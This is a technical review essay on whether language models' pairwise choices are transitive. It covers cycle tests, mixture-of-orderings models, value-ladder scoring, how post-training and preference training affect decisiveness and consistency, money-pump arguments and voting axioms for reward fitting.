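The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferred outcomes made no reliable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement, whereas telling the models to make an effort improved 25 of the 28. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high and low utility ended in a tie. Larger utility gaps didn't reliably produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

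One objection to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a less technical account of the same experiments, was that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes affected quality in the same kind of prompt, and that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. The first point is weaker, because a model trained to avoid harm might write worse after reading about bioweapons whether or not it believed the offer.

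Another commenter pointed to evidence that models' reports of how motivating they find tasks match their choices between tasks. The reply distinguished preferences between tasks from preferences between outcomes, because a model that says it likes a task may only be predicting that it will do the task well. The experiment kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that preferences found in this way do not act as incentives. The evidence supports this well for effort on these writing tasks, but other behavior could still depend on the preferences. The result also doesn't show whether the choices are transitive, since a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest.

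### A test for more than one ordering

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* looked for inconsistency that a cycle count could miss. It tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. Models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, the more populous of two American cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triads. The study worded each question four ways, presented the options in both orders, labeled them with random letters, and sampled answers repeatedly.

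It ordered the items in each triad by Borda count and measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time, so the shortfall is 15 percentage points if it does so 65% of the time and zero if it does so 85% of the time. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all triads.

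Some shortfall will appear by chance, because each rate comes from a limited number of answers. To estimate how much, the study fitted a single curve that predicts the choice rate for any pair from the difference between the two Borda counts. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls and gives 50% when the counts are equal. The study then simulated 1,000 datasets from these predictions, with the same number of answers per pair, and compared their average shortfalls with the average shortfall in the real data.

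The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. In one triad, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when the test was repeated separately for each wording and order, so pooling different prompts can't explain it.

When there are many answers, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the sacrifice task.

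The test is also approximate because it treats equal differences in Borda count as equal differences in score, which the study's derivation justifies only when the scores are close together. More importantly, the study claims to rule out every random utility model, meaning any model in which the option with the higher noisy score wins. That conclusion holds only if the noise has the same distribution for every option. The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues allows unequal noise, as in the example with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, so a single ranking with unequal noise could account for some of the violations.

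### The mixture model

The study explains the violations by the switching between transitive orderings described earlier, which it compares to voting in a parliament. For each answer, the proposed mixture model first picks an ordering k with probability π_k. It then chooses i over j with probability

α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) · σ( θ_ik − θ_jk )

where θ_ik is the score of item i in ordering k. The constant α_k is the chance of a coin flip, which the study included because language models often refuse to choose in hard cases or say that they are picking at random. With only one ordering and α equal to zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

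The study reports an effective number of orderings, exp( −Σ π_k log π_k ), where π_k is the weight of ordering k. It is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. The model fits human answers to the sacrifice task with three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. The ordering with the most weight gives priority to sparing children and pregnant women, and the second to sparing people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, which resembles the human one with the most weight. Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model from the same family, has about two orderings, and its overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4's.

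To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the study withheld all answers about a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the missing rates. The mixture usually did at least as well as models with a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and the sacrifice task, and small or absent for jokes and populations. The study attributes the small gains to those tasks needing only about one ordering, but it estimates more than 1.5 orderings for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations, so extra orderings don't always improve predictions.

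The number of orderings also does not closely follow the size of the violations. The next table gives the median excess shortfall across the eight combinations of wording and order, along with the effective number of orderings from the pooled data.

| Model | Task | Excess shortfall, percentage points | Effective orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Sacrifice | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Sacrifice | 7.8 | 4.9 |
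| OLMo 3 7B | Half-lives | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Half-lives | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Sacrifice | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Jokes | 1.1 | 3.1 |

OLMo's choices about half-lives are among the most inconsistent in the study, yet the mixture model yields only one ordering for them. Switching between orderings therefore can't fully explain the inconsistency. Other possible explanations are unequal noise and noise that affects related items together, though the study says it cannot distinguish the latter from a mixture of orderings.

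The estimated numbers of orderings are also uncertain. The study allowed at most five, and in simulations its method recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five, so estimates near five are doubtful. Four of the fits failed the study's convergence checks. No independent evidence, such as the models' written reasoning or internal activations, yet links the orderings to anything inside the models. The study claims only that the models behave as if they had these orderings.

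A more direct check would be to look for triads where the rates of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to clearly more than 2, the maximum for any mixture of rankings. The study doesn't report this check.

### Cycles about facts

Questions about city populations have correct answers that form a ranking, so any cycle must involve a mistake. Most of the models violated strong stochastic transitivity on these questions by more than a negligible amount, and the errors centered on particular cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, 41st in its main ordering but third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

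The study gives conflicting figures for how common these violations are. Its main text reports that 5.7% of triads on average violate the condition, and 13.8% of those that include Denver. Its appendix gives an overall rate of 42% for DeepSeek-R1. The pattern for individual cities is more reliable than either overall rate.

Multiple orderings may not reflect multiple values. The study calls the factual cases "structured confusion" and the moral ones "value pluralism", but the same statistical model describes both. Inconsistent choices about whom to sacrifice could also come from confusion about the question, and the choice rates alone can't show whether they do.

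### How the findings fit together

The Denver case shows how a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity without any majority cycle. In a simplified version, the model always answers according to one of two orderings, using the first for 40% of its answers and the second for 60%. Denver is above cities X and Y in one ordering and below them in the other, while X is above Y in both.

| Choice | First ordering (40%) | Second ordering (60%) | Overall rate |
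|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Y over Denver | No | Yes | 60% |
| X over Denver | No | Yes | 60% |

The majority choices rank X first, Y second and Denver third, so the cycle rate is zero. But strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to choose X over Denver 100% of the time, and it falls 40 percentage points short. If researchers asked each question only once, they would see a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as with random choices. A majority cycle needs at least three fixed orderings, with none used more than half the time, because with only two the more common one always decides the majority.

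The two studies also used very different options. Most people would find it easy to choose between a kayak and an asteroid impact, but not between two mediocre jokes or two obscure isotopes. A random triad from the 500 outcomes is likely to contain options that differ greatly in value, which makes a cycle unlikely. The same model can produce more cycles when the options are closer in value. GPT-4o, one of the five proprietary models in *Utility Engineering*, had a cycle rate of 4.7% when Jahan and colleagues used it to judge long answers.

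Smaller models also had more cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Its rates below 1% come from its largest models, which included one with 405 billion parameters, while all seven models in the study of multiple orderings had 35 billion or fewer. Both studies list Qwen 2.5 14B among their models, so researchers could run both tests on it with the same set of options, but neither study reports doing so.

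### What it means for a model to have a transitive preference

The claim that a model has transitive preferences is best supported when it refers to majority choices, meaning the option the model usually picks from each pair. For a particular set of options and way of asking, these choices follow a ranking with few exceptions. The evidence for this is good for large models and varied outcomes. The ranking can still be wrong about close options, and it gives little information about how often the model will depart from it.

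The statement could also mean that one score per option predicts the choice rates, apart from equal random noise. The study of multiple orderings gives good evidence against this for small and medium-sized models. The question is open for the largest models, because a low cycle rate and accurate predictions of the favored option don't show whether the scores also predict the choice rates.

If the mixture explanation is right, each answer comes from a transitive ordering, but the model uses more than one. A user who asks a question once gets an answer from whichever ordering the model happens to use, and averaging over many answers may hide the differences between orderings. Predicting what a model will recommend to one person therefore requires the separate orderings as well as the overall ranking.

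None of these meanings implies that the model wants the outcomes it ranks highly or will act to bring them about. The results also don't show where the order came from, because all the models in the three studies had already been through instruction tuning or similar training.

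## Does preference training make a model's choices more transitive?

Post-training (everything developers do after pretraining) seems to make a model's choices more decisive and may make them more transitive. We don't know how much of this comes from preference training, because the studies that compare models before and after training either change several things at once or measure something other than cycles. The clearest effect on transitivity comes from an experiment that trained a model on comparisons with the cycles removed, but the experiment used neither a reward model nor DPO.

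A direct test would ask a model the same questions in the same way just before and just after its preference training, and compare how often its choices form cycles. None of the comparisons below does all of this.

### A base model on value ladders

*Incoherent Values?* reports the largest difference between a base model and its post-trained version. The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each to make seven-tier ladders. In one ladder, a person feels a faint flicker of contentment in tier 1, is happy for ten minutes in tier 4, and feels happier than ever before in tier 7. The researchers then asked models to choose between each tier and a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death.

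The seven win rates against one alternative make a curve. If a model values each tier more than the one below, the curve should never fall, though it may stay level. With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model has 3,000 curves, and its main score is the share that never fall. The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The results for GLM-4.5, the only model tested both before and after post-training, were:

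| Version of GLM-4.5 | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise | Fit of the closest one-directional curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.1% | 87.4% | 0.964 |
| Post-trained, reasoning off | 79.5% | 79.1% | 0.957 |
| Post-trained, reasoning on | 70.7% | 75.8% | 0.955 |

The project page for *Incoherent Values?* concludes that more post-training seems to make models more coherent. It also says the GLM-4.5 result strongly supports the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible personas and that post-training selects from them.

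The last two columns suggest a much smaller change. The base model had more curves with a significant rise than either post-trained version, and its curves were at least as close to a one-directional trend. At least 77% of the base model's curves must have risen overall but dipped at some point.

### How the scoring affects the result

The researchers scored the two versions differently. They asked the post-trained model about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of 0. Answers at that setting barely vary, so win rates tend to be near 0%, 50% or 100%, and neighboring tiers often tie. For the base model, they used the log-probabilities of the answers, but the paper doesn't explain how they converted these into win rates. If they used the probabilities themselves, ties would be rare and even a tiny dip in win rate would count as a failure.

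A made-up example shows how much this could matter. The first row gives a model's probability of choosing the ladder option at each tier. The second gives the win rate if researchers record only the more probable answer.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 42% | 45% | 53% | 52% | 58% | 61% | 66% |
| More probable answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

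Both curves describe the same model, but the first fails because of a one-point dip at tier 4, while the second passes. The score expected by chance also changes. About 6% of the time (8 in 128), seven random yes-or-no answers would form a curve that never falls, compared with 1 time in 5,040 for seven random probabilities.

A model can also score well by ignoring the tiers. A model that always chose the alligator would have perfectly level curves and score 100%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly, the lowest share of any model. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without a significant rise.

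The paper also contradicts itself about the base model. An appendix says that the model's trend was strong but in the wrong direction, meaning that it preferred the worse tiers. But the significance test counts only rising curves, so a result of 87.4% implies the opposite. Directly comparing two tiers of the same ladder would show which one the base model prefers. The post-trained version chose the better tier in 98.6% of these comparisons with reasoning off, but the GPUs needed to test the base model were unavailable. Without that test, we can't tell whether the base model's falling curves contradict its own preferences or only the ladder's intended order.

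A curve can also fall without a cycle. Suppose a model nearly always prefers tier 5 to tier 4. If it chooses tier 4 over the alligator 60% of the time but tier 5 over the alligator only 40% of the time, its majority choices form a cycle. If those rates are 90% and 70%, there is no cycle, because the majority choices rank tier 5 first, tier 4 second and the alligator last. This second case still violates moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to choose tier 5 over the alligator at least 90% of the time. The score counts both cases as failures, so it can't be converted into a cycle rate.

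Finally, base models are poorly suited to this kind of question because they have learned to continue text, not to follow an instruction to answer "A" or "B". Using log-probabilities avoids unusable answers, but it doesn't show that the model treats the prompt as a question about its preferences. The GLM-4.5 comparison is therefore good evidence that post-training changes how a model responds to such prompts, but only weak evidence that it removes preference cycles. Even if both models were scored the same way, the comparison would measure the effect of all post-training, not preference training alone.

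### Decisiveness

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured decisiveness in models with different training histories. They asked each model to choose between pairs from a set of 500 items, fitted a Thurstonian utility model to the choices, and computed

μ-decisiveness = average over pairs of | 2 · P(x over y) − 1 |

where P is the fitted probability. Multiplied by 100, the result is 0 if every choice is a coin flip and 100 if every choice is certain.

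Two versions of Qwen3-14B give a rough before-and-after comparison. The version its developer post-trained scored 65.3, meaning it picks its favored option about 83% of the time on average. Nutter and colleagues made their own version by training the base model on some additional educational web text, then on 200,000 examples of instruction following, science and software engineering. It scored 17.6, or about 59%. The model's choices were still close to random after this modest instruction tuning, but much more decisive after the developer's full post-training. The comparison can't show which part of the full post-training was responsible.

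The study's main purpose was to find a less damaging way to do synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents to give it a new belief or behavior. Applying this training directly to post-trained models reduced decisiveness from 65.3 to 33.4 for Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. The alternative method, grafting, trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model. It reduced decisiveness less, to 44.5 for Qwen and 73.3 for Llama.

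They repeated the experiment on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The final Instruct model scored 61.3. Adding a weight change learned at the supervised fine-tuning, DPO or final checkpoint reduced this to between 31.9 and 44.2. With a weight change learned before any instruction tuning, the score was 63.4.

Training on documents involves no comparisons between responses and no reward, yet it can halve a model's measured decisiveness. A change in decisiveness after preference training could therefore be a side effect of any further training. To rule this out, researchers would need a second copy of the model, given the same amount of training without preference data.

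Nutter and colleagues treat μ-decisiveness as a measure of coherence, but it can't count cycles, because fitted utilities always rank the items. A low score has several possible causes:

- The model answers at random.
- The model always picks the option in the same position.
- The model's choices are firm but cyclic, so no set of utilities fits them and the fitted probabilities move toward 50%.

A 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model seems to show the effect of option order. After supervised fine-tuning, its decisiveness was 98.2 on the raw measure but only about 62 on the fitted one, and its order consistency was 69.8. One would expect these figures if the model answered nearly every prompt with certainty but often changed its answer when the options switched places.

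### Training for reasoning

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of gambles. They changed the order of the gambles, described the outcomes as gains or losses, and either stated the probabilities or showed a history of past payoffs. They also varied whether the model had to explain its choice.

The models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 or more with the rule of always taking the higher expected payoff. A model that always followed this rule would choose transitively. Conversational models' choices had correlations below 0.5 with the rule and depended strongly on the order and wording of the options.

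To find the cause, Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family that were trained differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. They saw a similar split between versions of Qwen3-30B and of OLMo 3 7B. They concluded that training for mathematical reasoning made the main difference and that other parts of training had limited impact. They describe alignment with human preferences as part of how developers train language models, so their conclusion counts against a large effect of preference training on these choices. But the study measured decisiveness and sensitivity to presentation, not cycles, so preference training could still affect transitivity.

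Letting a model reason before it answers can also change its consistency without further training. In *Incoherent Values?*, turning reasoning on raised the share of curves that never fell from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54.1% to 74.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4. The gains were small for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5 got worse.

Older models showed the opposite result. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), who are not the group that proved the theorems about Condorcet cycles, tested ten models on three tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. They suggest that a model may apply a different standard each time it reasons about a pair. These models predate current reasoning models, so the two sets of results need not conflict,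 but more reasoning doesn't always make choices more transitive.

### Mistral and Zephyr

The same 2024 study includes Zephyr-7B-beta, which was trained with DPO, and a related model, Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues asked the models which of two summaries was more coherent, which of two documents was more relevant to a search query, and which of two events came later. They measured transitivity as the share of random sets of five items whose comparisons contained no cycle. They also measured how often a model chose the same item when the order of the two was reversed.

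| Task | Transitivity: Mistral | Transitivity: Zephyr | Same verdict in both orders: Mistral | Same verdict in both orders: Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 95.1% | 87.8% | 59.9% | 52.8% |
| Documents | 90.5% | 91.5% | 68.0% | 63.8% |
| Events | 95.9% | 93.5% | 73.9% | 77.8% |

Zephyr was less transitive than Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on two tasks and slightly more transitive on one. The Mistral model had its own instruction tuning, whereas Zephyr's developers started from Mistral's base model, used different instruction data, and then applied DPO. Any difference between the two models could therefore come from the instruction data instead of DPO.

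The underlying cycle rates may be closer together than the percentages are. A set of five items contains ten triads, and if the set has any cycle, between one and five of those triads are cyclic. On the summaries, therefore, between 1.2% and 6.1% of Zephyr's triads were cyclic, compared with 0.5% to 2.5% of Mistral's. If answers were random, only 12% of five-item sets would be free of cycles.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm in the paper's appendix always puts the lower-numbered item of each pair first. A model that always picked the first item would rank item 1 above item 2, item 2 above item 3, and so on. It would have no cycles and score 100% without reading the items. On the summaries, Mistral changed its verdict for 40% of pairs when the items switched places, so part of its high score may come from position bias. The comparison provides no evidence that DPO makes choices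 more transitive, but it's too confounded to rule out an effect.

### Training on cycle-free comparisons

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues changed the labels but kept the model the same. They used ordinary supervised training on human comparisons of summaries to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to answer "which summary is better?" with the correct letter, "A" or "B".

The original labels contained few cycles, partly because labelers had compared only some of the pairs. The researchers added noise by flipping 10% of the labels at random. Their method, REPAIR, then estimated a ranking of the summaries from the noisy labels, scoring each summary by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. The researchers used this ranking to generate a new set of comparisons without cycles, including pairs that labelers had never judged.

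| Training data | Transitivity over five items | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
| Labels with 10% flipped | 91.9% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| Cycle-free comparisons | 95.4% | 91.2% | 70.1% |

Training on the noisy labels produced most of the improvement, 10.8 of the 14.3 percentage points. The cycle-free comparisons added the remaining 3.5. Position bias can't easily explain either gain, because the models also became more consistent when the summaries switched places.

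The extra 3.5 points are weak evidence on their own. The untrained model scored 81.1% in this test but 84.7% in another table for the same dataset, so differences of this size can arise between runs. The cycle-free set was also about twice as large as the noisy one. But when the researchers reduced the cycle-free set to the same size, it still led to higher transitivity than the noisy labels, at 96.3% compared with 92.4%. On a dataset of search results, the scores were 91.3% and 86.7%.

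The researchers also estimated the ranking with a Bradley-Terry model. This produced the highest transitivity of the three ranking methods they compared, 98.6%, although the differences were small. The Bradley-Terry scores made a model's choices more transitive only because the researchers used them to rewrite the answers to the questions they later asked. This is the effect of consistent labels discussed earlier, and it doesn't require a scalar reward during training.

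Estimating a ranking removes cycles and random errors together, so the benefit could come from cleaner labels in general rather than from removing cycles specifically. Agreement with people did not improve, which suggests that the new labels were more consistent with each other but not more accurate. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on the original, unflipped labels, so it doesn't show how much REPAIR would help with unaltered human feedback.

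### Other explanations for transitive choices

Differences in scale can distort comparisons between models, though not between two versions of the same model. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models. The ladder scores in *Incoherent Values?* follow size less closely. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.4 Mini, and Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model scored above both. Because the ladder score also rewards level curves, these results are better evidence that the test measures something different from cycle frequency than evidence that scale doesn't matter.

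Models may learn much of their preference ordering during pretraining. People usually write about more happiness as better than less, so a base model could learn this ranking without any preference labels. If the significance test for GLM-4.5 Base is right, most of its curves already rose before post-training. Liu and colleagues suggest that Phi-3 models are consistent because their synthetic training text is cleaner and contains fewer contradictions, but they did not test this by changing the text.

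*Incoherent Values?* also attributes differences between subjects to the training text. With reasoning off, models averaged 68% on life and species but only 40% on religion, where people disagree more. But religion had only one ladder, compared with four for life and species, so a few badly written tiers could have produced the gap. GPT-5.5 checked each step of the original 146 ladders for confounding changes, and only nine ladders passed outright. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check.

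Better instruction following could explain part of any gain over a base model. The lightly tuned Qwen model that scored 17.6 for decisiveness also scored 45.3% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions about length and format. The developer's version scored 81.8% with reasoning on. A model that misunderstands the question, or doesn't reliably answer in the requested format, will look inconsistent whatever it prefers. Supervised fine-tuning could fix this without preference training.

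If a model becomes more decisive, its choices can look more transitive even though it still favors the same options. In the ladder test, training that pushed each probability toward 0% or 100% could hide small dips, much as recording only the more probable answer did in the made-up example.

Consistent labels have the best experimental support because REPAIR changed the labels while keeping the starting model, the questions and the training objective the same. None of the studies above changes only the objective. An experiment that did would train two copies of a model on the same cyclic feedback, one with a Bradley-Terry objective and the other with a Nash objective, and then ask both to choose between the responses.

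Such an experiment should use feedback on responses to ordinary prompts, with no choice questions among the training examples. If the scalar form of the reward carries over to choices, the Bradley-Terry copy should choose more transitively than the Nash copy. If both copies choose as the starting model does, what they learned about writing responses probably didn't affect their choices.

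## Should training remove cycles or keep them?

Developers who find cycles in their feedback can remove them before training or use a method that keeps them. Removing cycles makes sense if they are mistakes, but if they come from people who disagree, removing them favors some people's preferences over others'.

### Money pumps

The classic objection to cyclic preferences is that a trader can exploit them. Suppose an AI agent that shops for a user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with C.

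| Trade | The agent gives | The agent gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and $1 | B | $1 |
| 2 | B and $1 | A | $2 |
| 3 | A and $1 | C | $3 |

The agent is back where it started but $3 poorer, and the trader can begin again, which makes this a money pump. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that money pumps can exploit intransitive preferences in language models.

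An agent that looks ahead can refuse the second trade. Suppose it knows that the trader will offer these three trades and leave after any refusal. If it held A, it would accept the last trade and end up with C. Accepting the second trade therefore means ending up with C instead of B, and it prefers B, so it would refuse. The first trade is then a choice between B and C, so the agent pays $1 for B, keeps it, and is better off by its own standards.

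But a different series of offers can exploit even this agent. Suppose it owns A, and the trader makes these offers in turn, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay $1 to end the dealing and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

The agent could keep A for free by refusing every offer. However, it knows that it would accept C at the end, and it prefers B to C, so it would take B when offered. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B. The agent would rather have A and be $1 poorer, so it pays $1 to keep something it already owned. To avoid this, it would have to plan to refuse every offer and keep to the plan even when offered C.

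Transitive preferences don't fully protect an agent whose choices are noisy. Suppose the trader charges a fee too small to affect the agent's choices and repeats each offer until the agent accepts. The cyclic agent in the running example (90%, 60% and 60%) completes the circle every 4.4 offers on average. An agent that chooses A over B 3/4 of the time, B over C 2/3 of the time and A over C 6/7 of the time has no cycle, but it still completes the circle every 9.8 offers on average because it sometimes trades A for C. Either agent could protect itself by keeping a record of past trades and refusing to go in circles.

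Money pumps are a reason to want transitive choices from an agent, but that doesn't by itself justify wanting transitive feedback. Labelers who compare replies to a student aren't trading anything. A transitive reward can also still produce cyclic choices, so removing cycles from the feedback may leave an agent as exploitable as before.

Andrews's proposal acts on the model's choices directly. Besides the penalty for inconsistent purchases described earlier, he proposes one for inconsistent probabilities, equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. If a model gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance, that profit is 10 cents. He also discusses measuring inconsistent purchases by how much money a trader could extract from the model. In the earlier example with apples and pears, a trader could buy each bundle for $8 at one set of prices and sell it to the model for $10 at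 the other, making $4 on $20 of sales. This measure detects every violation, but it can jump when the model's purchases change slightly, which is inconvenient for training.

Andrews acknowledges that a model could pass all these tests and still have terrible goals. The penalties require the model to have some consistent objective, but they don't determine which one.

### Cleaning up errors

The argument for cleaning feedback is that many cycles are labeling errors. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, another version of *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to compare ten responses to each problem and found cycles for 64% of problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 38% in MATH. Ten responses form 120 triads, and a single cyclic triad is enough for a problem to count. If the judge never declared a tie,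 the 64% could come from as few as one cyclic triad in 190.

To remove the cycles, Hu and colleagues draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair of responses, weighted by the strength of the preference. They add up the weights from several judges, then delete the set of arrows with the smallest total weight that breaks every cycle. Finding the exact minimum can take too long, so they use an approximation. They then rank each response by how many others can be reached from it by following the remaining arrows.

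In the running example, the arrow from A to B has a weight of 80 (90% minus 10%), and the other two have weights of 20. Deleting either of the weaker arrows removes the cycle, leaving the ranking A, B, C or C, A, B. The method provides no principled way to choose between them.

Hu and colleagues tested the method by having judges select one of ten responses written by Qwen2-72B. The table shows average scores over five benchmarks.

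| Judge | With cycles | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| The three smaller judges combined | 54.87 | 56.05 |

The gains are small but consistent. Most of Qwen2-72B's improvement came from HumanEval, where it solved 13 more of the 164 problems.

The evidence that removing cycles improves training is weaker. Hu and colleagues used their method to pick the best of eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts, then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. A reward model gave the resulting Llama-2-7B an average score of 67.17, compared with 66.65 when they picked the longest response instead. They reported no training run that combined the judges without removing cycles, so the gain could come from combining the judges. REPAIR, the similar method described earlier, made a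 model's choices more transitive but did not make them agree more with people's choices.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, with enough judges, their method will very probably recover the true preferences. They assume that the true preferences contain no cycle and that each judge independently reverses each preference with the same probability, below one half. These assumptions are reasonable for math and code, where an answer is right or wrong. But if the judges were like the three consistent labelers in the earlier table, adding more of them would confirm the cycle instead of removing it.

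### Skywork-Reward-V2 and GraphDPO

Some developers remove inconsistent labels without looking for cycles. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cut 40 million preference pairs to 26 million. They first trained reward models on about a million pairs that people and language models had checked. They kept each remaining pair without further checking if the best reward model agreed with its label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again, with similar human-labeled examples as a guide. The team also filtered the pairs with a second reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

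Both filters are Bradley-Terry reward models. Labels that all agree with one such model cannot form a cycle, so filtering tends to remove cycles, even though the Skywork team describes no separate check for them.

The results suggest that many public labels are wrong. In an early experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, but adding checked pairs did. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them to the training data raised the best model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Human checking raised the score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they had written guidelines, search engines and other tools.

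However, most of these benchmarks treat one response as correct, so they cannot show whether filtering also removed legitimate disagreement. In the running example, the fitted ranking is A, C, B. A filter based on it would flag every label that prefers B to C or C to A, even though most labelers had those preferences. If a developer reversed all the flagged labels, every label would agree with a ranking that contradicts two of the three original majorities.

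Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, build an ordering into the training loss. Their method, GraphDPO, samples eight responses to a prompt and groups them into levels, with ties within each level. It then minimizes, for each response i that beats at least one other,

loss = −s_i + log Σ exp(s_k)

where s is the implicit reward from DPO and the sum runs over i and all the responses on lower levels. This is the negative log-probability of picking i from that group. With two responses, it reduces to the DPO loss.

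| Benchmark | DPO | Best other method tested | GraphDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 87.05% | 91.29% | 92.42% |
| MATH-500 (math) | 82.70% | 85.40% | 87.40% |
| APPS (code) | 68.35% | 68.96% | 72.93% |

Transitivity can't explain the gains in math, where answers are either right or wrong. With only two levels, there is no chain in which A beats B and B beats C. The researchers attribute the GSM8K gain to how the loss compares each correct response with all the incorrect ones. Only APPS had more levels, because it grades programs by the share of tests they pass, and the untrained model's responses spanned three or more levels on just 17.8% of its prompts. The levels also come from automatic checks, so there were no cycles to remove. A developer with cyclic human labels would have to remove the cycles before using GraphDPO, which the researchers have not tested on noisy human preferences.

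### When the labels aren't wrong

One argument for keeping cycles is that they can arise without any labeler making a mistake. The three labelers are each consistent, yet their majority preferences form a cycle. Removing it means overruling two of the three on at least one pair, and the data provide no basis for choosing which pair.

The model has to give some answer, and when majority preferences form a cycle, a majority will prefer an alternative to any answer it gives. A developer can still decide openly how to resolve the conflict. With a single score, the resolution depends on accidents of training, such as which pairs labelers happened to compare.

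*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that fitting the most likely scores makes sense if people are making noisy estimates of a common truth. When people have different values, the paper argues, a developer should judge the method as a voting rule, by whether it meets basic conditions of fairness.

### Two voting axioms

Bradley-Terry fitting can provably violate two conditions, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even when every pair of responses gets the same number of comparisons. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward ranks it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of responses form a ranking, the reward produces that ranking whenever the model can represent it.

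The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the final layer of a reward model with a fixed embedding. It uses six responses, three of them slight variations on the others. In the version below, two thirds of labelers weight the features 1 and 4, and the rest weight them −1 and 0. The last column uses the best-fitting Bradley-Terry weights, about 0.42 and 0.09.

| Response | Features | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
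|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

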